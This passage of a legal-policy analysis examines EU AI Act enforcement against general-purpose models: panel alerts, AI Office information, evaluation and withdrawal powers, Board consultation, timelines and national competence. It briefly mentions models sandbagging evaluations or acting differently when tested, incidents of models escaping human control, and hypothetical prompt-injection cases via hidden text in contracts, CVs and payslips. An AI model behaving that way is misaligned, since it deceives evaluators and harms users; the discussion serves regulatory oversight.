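The Commission's discretion over whether to act on an alert is harder to judge. One argument for it is that many alerts could be false alarms. When the potential harm is enormous, the panel could reasonably send an alert whenever it thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that the danger is real. As many as four in five alerts could then be wrong. If each alert led to a full evaluation of a model, the Office would quickly run out of staff and might have to drop a more urgent case of its own. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026.

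Alerts are unlikely to arrive in large numbers. Each one needs 31 specialists to agree, most of whom have other jobs, so the panel does much of the filtering before an alert reaches the AI Office. The Office can respond with a letter asking the provider for its test results, which takes far less work than an evaluation. It can also close an alert without explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because of poor evidence, a lack of available staff or the Commission's wish to avoid a quarrel with the company.

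The arguments about false alarms and staffing support letting the Office choose its response, but they do little to justify letting it stay silent. If the Office had to give the panel and the Board written reasons for every alert it closed, it would still be free to set priorities, and the work would take perhaps a few days per alert.

### Independence and time

The AI Act tries to keep the panel independent of both companies and governments. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) barred candidates who were employed by an AI provider or had a contract with one. The Implementing Regulation is a little looser and can be read to exclude only ties that could affect a member's independence. The declaration form covers jobs, consultancy, research funding and other links from the previous five years, as well as current investments.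 Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change.

Some links to industry are hard to avoid. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act negotiations, points out that leading researchers often have grants or testing contracts from AI companies. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) argues that this need not be a problem if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. The voting rule helps because a few members with conflicts of interest cannot send an alert on their own and would struggle to block one.

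Zenner was more worried that national quotas would fill the panel with generalists. He says the member states, which had to approve the Implementing Regulation, used this power to press for quotas. At least four fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. According to the European Commission's list, 49 do, and every EU country has at least one national on the panel. The other 11 could not send an alert or authorise a request for documents on their own.

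The panel depends on the Commission in several ways. The AI Office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat checks members for conflicts of interest and processes requests for their help. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair after the panel recommends them by simple majority, and it can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. These arrangements don't let the Office forbid an alert, but a panel that wanted to criticise the Office's inaction would rely on the Office's staff to organise the meeting.

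Time may be a bigger constraint than pressure. Membership is part-time, and members keep their ordinary jobs. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described Mantas Mazeika as one of its research scientists when it announced his appointment (CAIS, 2026). The Commission pays members only when it appoints them as rapporteur or contributor for a task that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are unpaid. They would have to run the tests, write up the reasons and persuade 31 people in their spare time, while a colleague advising on the Office's evaluation methods gets paid. This seems backwards for a system that relies on outsiders to notice what the Office has missed.

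### From the 2025 plan to the first meetings

In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began. The Commission believed the AI Office could start acting on them in August 2025, even with few formal tools, and hoped this would encourage companies to sign the Code of Practice.

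The plan depended on a panel that did not yet exist. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the European Commission took another eight and a half months to choose the members. It announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). That left the new members about two of the twelve months to organise themselves, agree on procedures and identify a risk to warn about.

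In the meantime the Commission depended largely on what companies chose to show it. It welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* took this response as a sign of how much European regulators depended on voluntary cooperation. Revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model led to a question to the Commission about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A working panel could have examined either model and recorded any concerns. The Commission would still have lacked the power to compel an answer, but it would have had an independent opinion to compare with the companies' own.

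No qualified alert is public as of early December 2026. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which models escaped human control, and its chair briefed the AI Board on 18 November. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not mention an alert, and neither does Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), which covers the same weeks. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes the panel's first in-person meeting on 23 November, does not mention one either. Since nobody has to publish an alert, the panel could in theory have sent one that the Office closed without making it public.

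The panel has probably not sent any qualified alerts. Its members have so far worked mainly as advisers, and they contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn. An alert about the same incidents would have added little, because the Commission was already using one of the powers that an alert can trigger.

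## What the Commission can do with a warning, and when it must involve the AI Board

Once the AI Office decides to act on an alert, it can demand information from the provider, test the model, order changes or take the model off the market. The Commission can fine a provider that resists. Only some of these steps require an earlier one, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as escalating in sequence. Whether an earlier step is required makes a difference of weeks or months to how soon a warning can lead to an order. The same powers are available when the warning is an incident report, a complaint or a whistleblower's message.

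### Demanding information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may demand the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Act does not fix the length of the deadline.

On its own initiative, the Commission can ask for additional information only to assess compliance, not simply to learn about a danger. If the scientific panel makes a well-founded request, the Commission can also demand what the panel needs for its own tasks. The compliance limit hardly matters for a systemic-risk model, because Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, so almost any question about a danger also concerns compliance. For the model that gave usable help with sabotaging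 a water plant in 12 of 50 attempts, the Commission could ask for the provider's own tests on attacks against infrastructure and for records of similar requests from real users. Without a request from the panel, it would be harder to justify the same questions about a smaller model, which Article 55 does not cover.

The power to request information is the easiest to use. The Office does not have to consult the AI Board before using it, and after an alert it only has to inform the Board first. But a request alone does not protect anyone, because the model stays on the market while the company prepares its answer.

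### Testing the model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office, after consulting the Board, to evaluate a model for two purposes. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert about a danger, without requesting information first.

The risk ground covers only models with systemic risk. If the panel warns about a model that hasn't been classified as one, the Commission must either designate it first or use the compliance ground.

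The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission adopts a decision specifying what access the provider must give and by when. It can demand the source code, the model's weights, access to the computers that run the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity.

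Industry and safety groups disagreed about these powers when the Commission consulted on a draft in spring 2026. *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), from the trade association CCIA Europe, called the access disproportionate. It said evaluators should start with an API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model, and go further only if necessary. It also argued that switching off logs conflicts with the provider's duty to protect the model against cyberattack.

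Uuk (2026) supported both powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. A company that can watch the tests could adjust the model's behaviour to suit them. Testers using API access may also be unable to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Uuk cites the evaluation organisation METR, which acknowledged that its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 model were not robust to sandbagging.

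The final rules keep both powers but limit them. Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's aims, and the Commission can switch off logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the tests require. Deep access seems justified for dangers that outsiders cannot see. The objection to switching off logging has some force, because if someone stole the weights through an evaluator's account, nobody could trace the theft without logs. Logs that the provider cannot read until the evaluation is over would probably solve most of the problem.

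The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It normally has to publish a call for candidates or use a list from an earlier call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which could save weeks. Article 92 expressly names the panel as a source of experts, so CCIA Europe is wrong to object that evaluations are not among the panel's tasks. Its worry about impartiality is more serious, since a member who has just persuaded 30 colleagues to send an alert has a reputation to protect. The Commission could avoid this problem by choosing members who did not work on the alert.

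Neither the Act nor the procedural rules set a length for evaluations, although Uuk had asked for a period that matched the model's complexity and risk. Checking the water-plant result might take a few days, while finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test could take months.

The AI Office is still working out some of its methods. In October 2026 it published a European Commission report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. An evaluation that had to start that month would probably rely on panel members and fairly simple tests.

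### Ordering changes or a withdrawal

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission may request three kinds of measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". These requests are in practice orders, because a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

The Commission can order a provider to comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping documentation and informing companies that build on the model. It does not need an evaluation for this. Such an order could help a little in an emergency, for example by making the provider tell its business customers about a dangerous weakness. This power does not cover Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to demand a missing risk assessment.

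The Commission must meet a stricter condition to order measures that reduce the danger itself, such as adding a filter or retraining the model. An evaluation under Article 92 must first have raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The panel's alert cannot replace that evaluation, however convincing it is.

The Commission can also restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches copies that customers already have. Article 93 does not mention an evaluation for these measures. Read literally, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a better filter, but not before it removes a model from the market.

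Lawmakers wrote the evaluation condition into one provision and left it out of the next, which covers restrictions. A company would argue that lawmakers still meant the Commission to complete an evaluation first, or see a milder order fail, because the harshest measure should not need the least evidence. But a restriction can be mild. For example, the Commission could stop new customers from signing up for a month, or limit the model's cybersecurity functions to customers whose identity the provider has checked.

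The literal reading is probably right, but it saves less time than it seems to, because the Commission would still have to show that the restriction was necessary and proportionate, and an evaluation is usually the best evidence for that. The faster route would be most defensible when there is already strong evidence, such as a test that anyone can repeat or the provider's own incident report.

A recall may achieve very little once anyone can download a model, because the provider can remove the files from its website but can't delete copies from thousands of private computers. The Commission would therefore have to act before the release, or as soon as possible after it.

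### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or measures, but the Act does not give the provider a right to insist on one. The law firm WSGR reports that the Office prefers to start with less formal "technical compliance dialogues", which it planned to continue after its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

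If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the danger during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This can happen quickly because Article 93 does not require an evaluation first. In the water-plant case, the provider might offer within a week to block the relevant requests and report the results monthly. The Commission could then get by agreement safeguards it could otherwise order only after testing the model.

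Dialogue can also cause long delays, because the Act sets no deadline for ending it. If the Office held a dialogue before each of the three steps and each took a month, an order would be delayed by three months. The provider has little reason to hurry while it can keep selling the model. The Office could fix this simply by announcing at the start that it will move to the next step after, say, two weeks without a usable offer.

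Another risk is that the Commission accepts weak commitments, which ends the case. The procedural rules allow it to reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, the decision relied on misleading information or the systemic risk changes significantly. But the Act does not list broken commitments among the grounds for a fine. Christoph compares the mechanism to commitments in EU competition law, where the Commission can fine a company directly for breaking them. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have to argue that a broken commitment counts as a breach of another duty, or start again with an order.

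### The provider's right to a hearing

Article 94 of the Act (reproduced in *Article 94* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) gives model providers the procedural rights that other companies have under EU product law, in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before it adopts the measure.

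The authority can skip the hearing if it needs to act urgently to protect health, safety or another public interest covered by the law. It must hear the company as soon as possible after acting and promptly review the measure. A restriction could therefore take effect on the day the Commission adopts it.

It is less certain whether the ten days also apply to a request for information or access. Article 90 refers to any "measure according to Articles 91 to 94", and a provider could argue that a request counts as one. That reading would add two weeks to every request and would make little sense, because a hearing is meant to let a company answer the case against it, and there may not be a case yet when the Commission sends a request.

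### Emergency measures

The Act's chapter on supervising model providers contains no express emergency power, but the Commission added one in Article 5(3) of the procedural rules. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act and if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Article 5(3) does not require the Commission to carry out an evaluation or consult the Board.

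CCIA Europe had asked the Commission to delete this power. It argued that the Act and EU product law allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements. It also said that suddenly banning a model could disrupt many products built on it. If the power stayed, CCIA Europe wanted a hearing and evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission did not add these safeguards to Article 5(3), but Article 94 of the Act already guarantees a hearing before the measure or, in urgent cases, soon after it.

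The argument about legal authority is harder to dismiss. The Act lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine, and keeping a product off the market looks like more than an arrangement for such proceedings. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the procedural rules only organise how it does so in an emergency. That answer works only if Article 93 allows a restriction without an evaluation, in which case the Commission could have used Article 93 directly. If a court decided that Article 93 requires an evaluation first, the emergency power would be much more useful but also much easier to challenge.

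Uuk supported interim measures but called it arbitrary that the draft allowed them only before the Commission opens proceedings for a fine. The final text keeps this limit. If the Commission had opened proceedings over a late incident report and then learned that people were using the same model to help them attack hospitals, it would have to treat the new danger as a separate case or rely on Article 93.

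The emergency rule on interim measures also requires an infringement, which would be hard to find for a model released before August 2025 because those models have a grace period until August 2027. A restriction under Article 93 does not require an infringement. The Act also does not expressly list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine. It would probably be safest for the Commission to base an urgent restriction on both Article 93 and the emergency rule, so that the decision could stand if one of them failed.

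### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for breaking the rules, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, perhaps confusing Article 101 with Article 99, which has a 1% tier for misleading national authorities. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €300 million under the lower tier, but it is €900 million under Article 101. With a lower tier, a company that expected a damaging evaluation might find it cheaper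 to refuse access. The single maximum removes that incentive, at least in principle.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The draft had allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks and up to two months in complex cases. The provider can also consult the Commission's file, with limits to protect confidential material. If the proceedings began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, that company can comment before the Commission closes them. The scientific panel has no equivalent right when its alert prompted the case.

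A fine usually comes too late to stop an immediate danger. The closest precedent is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Christoph, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the act's duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The prospect of a fine can still persuade a company to obey an order sooner.

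Daily penalties would put more pressure on a company that kept ignoring an order. Both Article 101 and the procedural rules mention "periodic penalty payments", but as Uuk pointed out in April 2026, neither the Act nor the draft rules set out the grounds, procedure or maximum for them. The final rules did not add these details, so the Commission would struggle to impose such penalties.

### What the AI Board can do

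After an alert, the AI Office must inform the AI Board before the Commission uses its powers, and must also inform the Board of any measures. The Act sets no minimum period between informing the Board and acting, so an email on the same morning would be enough. Because this duty is in the Act's article on alerts, the Commission can probably request information without telling the Board first when the warning comes from a whistleblower or an incident report.

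Whatever the source of the warning, however, the Office must consult the Board on an evaluation, but the Board has no veto. The Board can also give unsolicited advice, including on how the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 66*). If a majority of governments were worried about a model, they could therefore publicly urge the Commission to act, but could not compel it to.

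The Commission has reasons to consult the member states before it restricts a model. Withdrawing a widely used model could stop software in hospitals, banks and government offices, and national officials know better than the Commission which services would fail. These effects matter much more for a restriction than for a test, but the Act requires consultation only before a test.

The European Commission lists ten AI Board meetings between 10 September 2024 and 18 November 2026. The gaps between them averaged 89 days and ranged from 41 to 116. A request that arrived on a random day in that period would have waited about 47 days on average for the next meeting. The Commission expects the next meeting in early March 2027, at least 103 days after the November 2026 meeting.

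The Office does not have to wait that long. The European Artificial Intelligence Board's (2024) rules of procedure allow written votes on opinions, with at least five working days to reply, and count silence as agreement. A majority of the members, 14 of 27, can stop a written vote and force a meeting, which the Office must call as soon as possible. Online meetings normally require ten days' notice, but in urgent cases the documents can go out three days before. Even a reluctant Board would probably delay an evaluation by only two or three weeks.

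Article 92 does not specify what counts as consulting the Board. The Office could perhaps send its plan to the members, invite comments by a deadline and proceed without a vote. A written vote would be safer, because a provider could later claim that the consultation was not genuine.

The Board endorsed new rules of procedure on 18 November, which will apply from the March meeting. They may change the periods for written votes, but the main change the European Commission describes is an elected chair with a two-year term. The Irish presidency of the Council chaired the November meeting, and Uuk names Jean Carberry as the Board's chair that month. Under the 2024 rules, the chair can demand a meeting, propose a written vote and approve the shorter notice for documents. A chair who serves for two years is more likely than one who serves for six months to know the AI Office's staff and the procedure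 when an urgent case arrives. However, a chair who sees no urgency could also cause slight delays over a longer period.

### From an alert to an order

Suppose the panel sends a complete alert on Monday 11 January 2027 about a model that the Commission already lists as having systemic risk. The AI Office wants to order a new safeguard, which requires an evaluation, and it skips the optional dialogues. The calendar uses the Board's 2024 periods for written votes.

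| Step | Date | What the rules fix | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office receives the alert | 11 January | – | The alert is complete |
| Office decides to act and informs the Board | 18 January | Two weeks at most; no minimum | One week |
| Board finishes its written vote | 25 January | At least five working days | No majority forces a meeting |
| Commission demands access | 26 January | No minimum | The decision is ready |
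| Provider gives access | 2 February | Commission sets the deadline | One week |
| Evaluation ends | 2 March | No length | Four weeks |
| Provider finishes its response to the planned order | 16 March | At least ten working days, unless urgent | Commission sends the plan on 2 March |
| Commission orders the safeguard | 19 March | No minimum | Three days to consider the response |

The process takes 67 days. The fixed minimum periods add up to only 15 working days, or three weeks, and the rest depends on how quickly the Commission, the provider and the evaluators work. In an urgent case, the Commission could postpone the hearing and issue the order around 5 March.

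If the Commission read Article 93 literally and restricted the model without an evaluation, it could send the provider its plan on 18 January. The hearing would end on 1 February and the order could follow on 4 February, 24 days after the alert. The Commission could adopt an emergency measure on 21 January, assuming officials needed three days to draft it. The law sets no minimum period for such a measure, so in theory the Commission could adopt one on the day it received the alert.

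A much slower case would also be lawful. The Office might take its full two weeks to decide, talk to the provider for a month and then allow four weeks for an answer to its questions, which would take it to late March. If it then put the evaluation on the agenda of the next Board meeting instead of asking for a written vote, it would probably wait until June. Arranging access might take a week, the evaluation three months and further dialogue another month. After the hearing, the order would arrive in November, ten months after the alert, and the model could stay on the market throughout.

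The 67-day calendar also assumes that the Commission's lawyers and political leaders approve each decision almost at once. Such quick approval may be realistic after a disaster, but it is less likely when the danger has so far appeared only in test results, especially if the provider is a large company with good lawyers.

### Review by the EU courts

A provider normally has two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul a binding decision. The challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so a restricted model stays restricted unless a judge grants a temporary suspension. To get one, the provider would have to show a plausible legal case and serious harm that it could not repair later, and the judge would weigh that against the danger to the public.

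Under Article 101, the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can annul an order to restrict a model, but they cannot replace it with a milder one. On technical questions, EU judges usually leave the Commission some room for judgement if it examined the evidence carefully and explained its reasoning. Skipping the evaluation would save about six weeks but would leave the Commission with less evidence to defend its decision.

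An emergency measure would carry a further legal risk. Although the period for challenging the procedural rules directly ended in October 2026, a company that received an interim measure could still argue that the rule behind it was invalid, probably on the grounds that CCIA Europe raised. A final judgment could take years, but if the company requested a temporary suspension, a judge could decide within weeks whether the model goes back on sale in the meantime.

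## Where the AI Office's competence ends and that of national authorities begins

According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers, and it must entrust that work to the AI Office. Responsibility for products built on the models is harder to assign, because Article 75 gives some of them to the Office and leaves the rest to national authorities. The Omnibus changed that division in July 2026. Sending a warning about a product to the wrong authority can delay it by weeks.

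### Article 75 before and after the Omnibus

The original Article 75 dealt with systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a laboratory's own chatbot. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* reproduces the old wording, under which the AI Office "shall have powers" to supervise these systems, including all the powers of a market surveillance authority. Those powers were not made exclusive, so French or Italian officials could have argued that they were free to open their own case about a chatbot the Office was already investigating. The wording also mentioned only "the same provider", and a group that trained its model in one subsidiary and sold the chatbot through another could have claimed to fall outside it.

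The new version has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Office is "exclusively competent" for a system built on a general-purpose model if one provider, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both. (An undertaking in EU law is roughly a business under common control, however many companies it consists of.)

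The Office is also exclusively competent for AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Office is competent regardless of who made the AI system or whether it uses a general-purpose model.

The AI Office's exclusive competence covers the system's provider. It covers a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. A school that uses a laboratory's chatbot therefore answers to its national authority for that use. If a huge online marketplace buys a customer-service agent from a small firm in Lisbon and builds it into its site, the AI Office supervises the small firm, while a national authority supervises the marketplace's use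 of the agent. This result is strange because recital 32 justifies central supervision by the reach of the platforms, not of their suppliers.

The AI Office has some stronger tools for the systems it supervises than for models. It can fine a company for breaking a binding commitment, and it must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches. It can also impose daily penalties. The cap on these is unclearly worded but is probably 5% of average daily turnover, or about €4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion. The rules on models have no clear equivalent, so when a laboratory has made both the model and the product, the Office may find it easier to act against the product. But it must still show a breach of a duty that applies to the product, and few duties apply to an ordinary chatbot beyond the Act's bans and transparency rules.

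The detailed procedure is less settled for these cases than for models. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to a draft that would set out part of it.

### What stays with national authorities

The rule about companies that make both the model and the system has four exceptions. Most of the supervisors listed in the right-hand column come from the European Commission's *Article 74*, which assigns high-risk systems to particular kinds of national authority.

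| Exception | What it covers | Usual national supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated products | AI systems related to products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The regulator for that product |
| Critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2) | Safety components for critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply | The authority the member state chooses |
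| Police, border authorities and financial institutions | AI systems that these bodies provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)" | Financial supervisor for financial institutions; data protection authority or an equally independent body for police and borders |
| Justice (Annex III, point 8) | AI systems for the administration of justice | Data protection authority or an equally independent body |

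AI systems that EU institutions sell or use also stay with the European Data Protection Supervisor.

The exception for police, borders and finance appears to contain a drafting mistake. Its condition refers to Article 74(6), which covers only financial institutions, while Article 74(8) covers police and border systems. If the condition applied to all three, the exception would never cover a police force or a border authority. A court would probably apply the condition only to financial institutions, since the references to police and borders would otherwise have no effect.

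This exception covers systems that the listed bodies provide, not systems they buy. If a laboratory sells a border authority a risk-scoring tool built on the laboratory's own model, the AI Office supervises the laboratory, and a national authority supervises the border officials who use the tool. Point 8 of Annex III covers both systems that help judges and systems meant to influence elections, but the exception mentions only the administration of justice. The Office therefore still supervises a laboratory's own election tools.

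None of the four exceptions applies to AI on very large platforms. On a literal reading, the AI Office would supervise a medical chatbot under the AI Act once a designated platform built it into its service, even if the chatbot was a medical device. The national medical regulator would still enforce medical device law.

### The negotiations

Marcelin described the Commission's November 2025 proposal as further centralisation. The Commission argued, in part, that supervision would be more coherent if the officials who already supervised the models and the largest platforms also supervised the products most closely tied to them.

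Member states worked through several versions of the text. On 18 February 2026, the Council's presidency presented national officials with a revised compromise, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2026), and 21 of the 27 governments sent written comments on the second compromise text. The exceptions for finance, police and courts are probably due in large part to the governments, whose own supervisors would otherwise have lost some of their work. The reason given in the final recitals is the "specific sectoral supervision" that already exists in some fields.

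Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, describes the change as strengthening the AI Office's role but accepts that specialised national supervisors should keep responsibility for their fields. It also stresses that the Commission must give the Office adequate staff and money.

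The AI Office must inform national authorities of certain steps in the cases it took over from them, but these duties do not give them a veto. Before it restricts or withdraws a system, the Office must notify the national authority in each affected market. It must also send a copy of any information request to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based.

### One fault in three settings

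Suppose it is early 2028, when the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems apply. An American laboratory's systemic-risk model is vulnerable to prompt injection: it follows instructions hidden in documents, such as white text on a white page that no human reader would notice.

A woman in Lyon asks the laboratory's own chatbot to summarise a contract from a stranger, and a hidden line in the contract makes the chatbot send the stranger her other files. The AI Office alone investigates under the AI Act, because the laboratory also made the model behind the chatbot. The Office may struggle to find a duty that the laboratory has broken with the chatbot itself, because an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk. It would more likely act against the laboratory over the model, under Article 55, and would have to argue that the flaw is serious enough to be a systemic risk. The French AI authority can only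 ask the Office to step in, but the French data protection authority can open its own case under the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves intact.

The same model runs inside the Milan firm's recruitment tool. An applicant hides the words "rank this candidate first" in a CV, and the tool ranks that applicant first. The firm is not part of the laboratory's group, so the Italian authority investigates. It can demand the firm's documentation and data. It can also demand the tool's source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have not been enough. It can then order the firm to fix the tool, perhaps by removing hidden text before a CV reaches the model.

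But the firm does not have the model's training records, and the Italian authority cannot order the laboratory to retrain the model, which only the Commission can do. If 400 other products use the model, national authorities could order 400 separate filters while the flaw remains in the model.

The firm may get further by itself, because Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus made it possible to fine breaches of this duty, which perhaps gives the Italian authority some indirect leverage over the laboratory.

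Finally, a bank in Madrid uses a credit-assessment system that the laboratory built on its own model. Hidden text in a payslip raises the applicant's score. The financial exception does not apply, because the bank uses the system but does not provide it. The AI Office therefore supervises the laboratory, while the Spanish financial supervisor oversees the bank's use. The Spanish supervisor can tell the bank to check every payslip by hand or to stop using the system, but cannot make the laboratory change it. If the case bears on the bank's financial soundness, the Spanish supervisor should also inform the European Central Bank.

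| Setting | Who investigates | Who can order a fix | Who can reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own chatbot | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |
| Milan firm's recruitment tool | Italian market surveillance authority | Italian authority, but only for the tool | AI Office |
| Bank using the laboratory's credit system | AI Office for the laboratory; Spanish financial supervisor for the bank | AI Office for the system; the supervisor for the bank's use of it | AI Office |

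The Madrid bank's case could change if the bank put its own name on the system. Under Article 25, a company that does this with a high-risk system normally becomes its provider. The financial exception would then apply, and the Spanish supervisor would probably become responsible for the whole system. The AI Office would remain responsible only for the model. Officials who receive a warning about the system would need to know whose name is on it, and perhaps what the contract says, before they could tell which authority is in charge.

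### How a national authority can ask for help

A national authority that traces a fault to a model can ask the AI Office for information or for action. The rules on when the Office must answer depend on which of these the authority requests and on whether the request concerns a model or a system.

Paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 75* lets an authority send the Office a reasoned request if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. Within 30 days, the Office must supply what it considers relevant. In the Milan case, this could include the laboratory's own tests for hidden instructions.

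The procedure's limits matter more than its 30-day deadline. The AI Office decides which information is relevant and may first have to get it from the laboratory, which could take up most of that time. The procedure also covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

Under Article 88(2), a national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's provider if this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority do its job. The Italian authority could ask for an evaluation of the laboratory's model. Article 88(2) sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the Commission to give reasons if it refuses. An authority that has seen a fault cause harm therefore has a weaker claim to a decision than the scientific panel, which needs only a reason to suspect a danger.

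For systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, the Omnibus lets a national authority ask the Office to use its powers. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and the rules it thinks the company has broken, and explain its suspicion. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not. If the French authority asked about the chatbot on 10 January 2028, the Office would have to reply by 10 May. The investigation itself would have no deadline, but the Office must report major developments.

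The request has to go through the country's single point of contact. Article 75a also lets an authority with "reason to suspect" a breach ask the Office informally to assess the matter. The sentence allowing this mentions no contact point or deadline. An authority that needs to act quickly could send the informal request at once and the formal one as soon as its evidence is ready.

National authorities can also help the AI Office. The Office can ask them to inspect a company's premises on its behalf, and it can borrow national experts if their employer agrees. This could be valuable to an office with few staff, if the national authority has people to spare.

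### When countries disagree about a national ban

A national authority that finds a dangerous AI system can start a process that ends in restrictions across the EU. The European Commission's *Article 79* requires the authority to evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system on its own market and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

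The other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified, and the other authorities must ensure that appropriate restrictions apply on their own markets.

The Union safeguard procedure under *Article 81* of the AI Act starts when there is an objection to a country's ban on an AI system, or when the European Commission considers the ban contrary to EU law. The Commission consults the country and the company, evaluates the ban, and decides within six months whether it is justified. If it is, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the country that imposed the ban must lift it.

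The six months run from the original notification, not from the objection. Suppose Italy bans the recruitment tool and notifies the others on 1 March 2028. Germany has until 1 June to object. If it objects on the last day, the Commission still must decide by 1 September, which leaves three months for the evaluation. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the periods shrink to 30 days for objections and 60 for the decision, so the deadlines in this example would be 31 March and 30 April. Article 81 does not suspend the Italian ban in the meantime or specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline.

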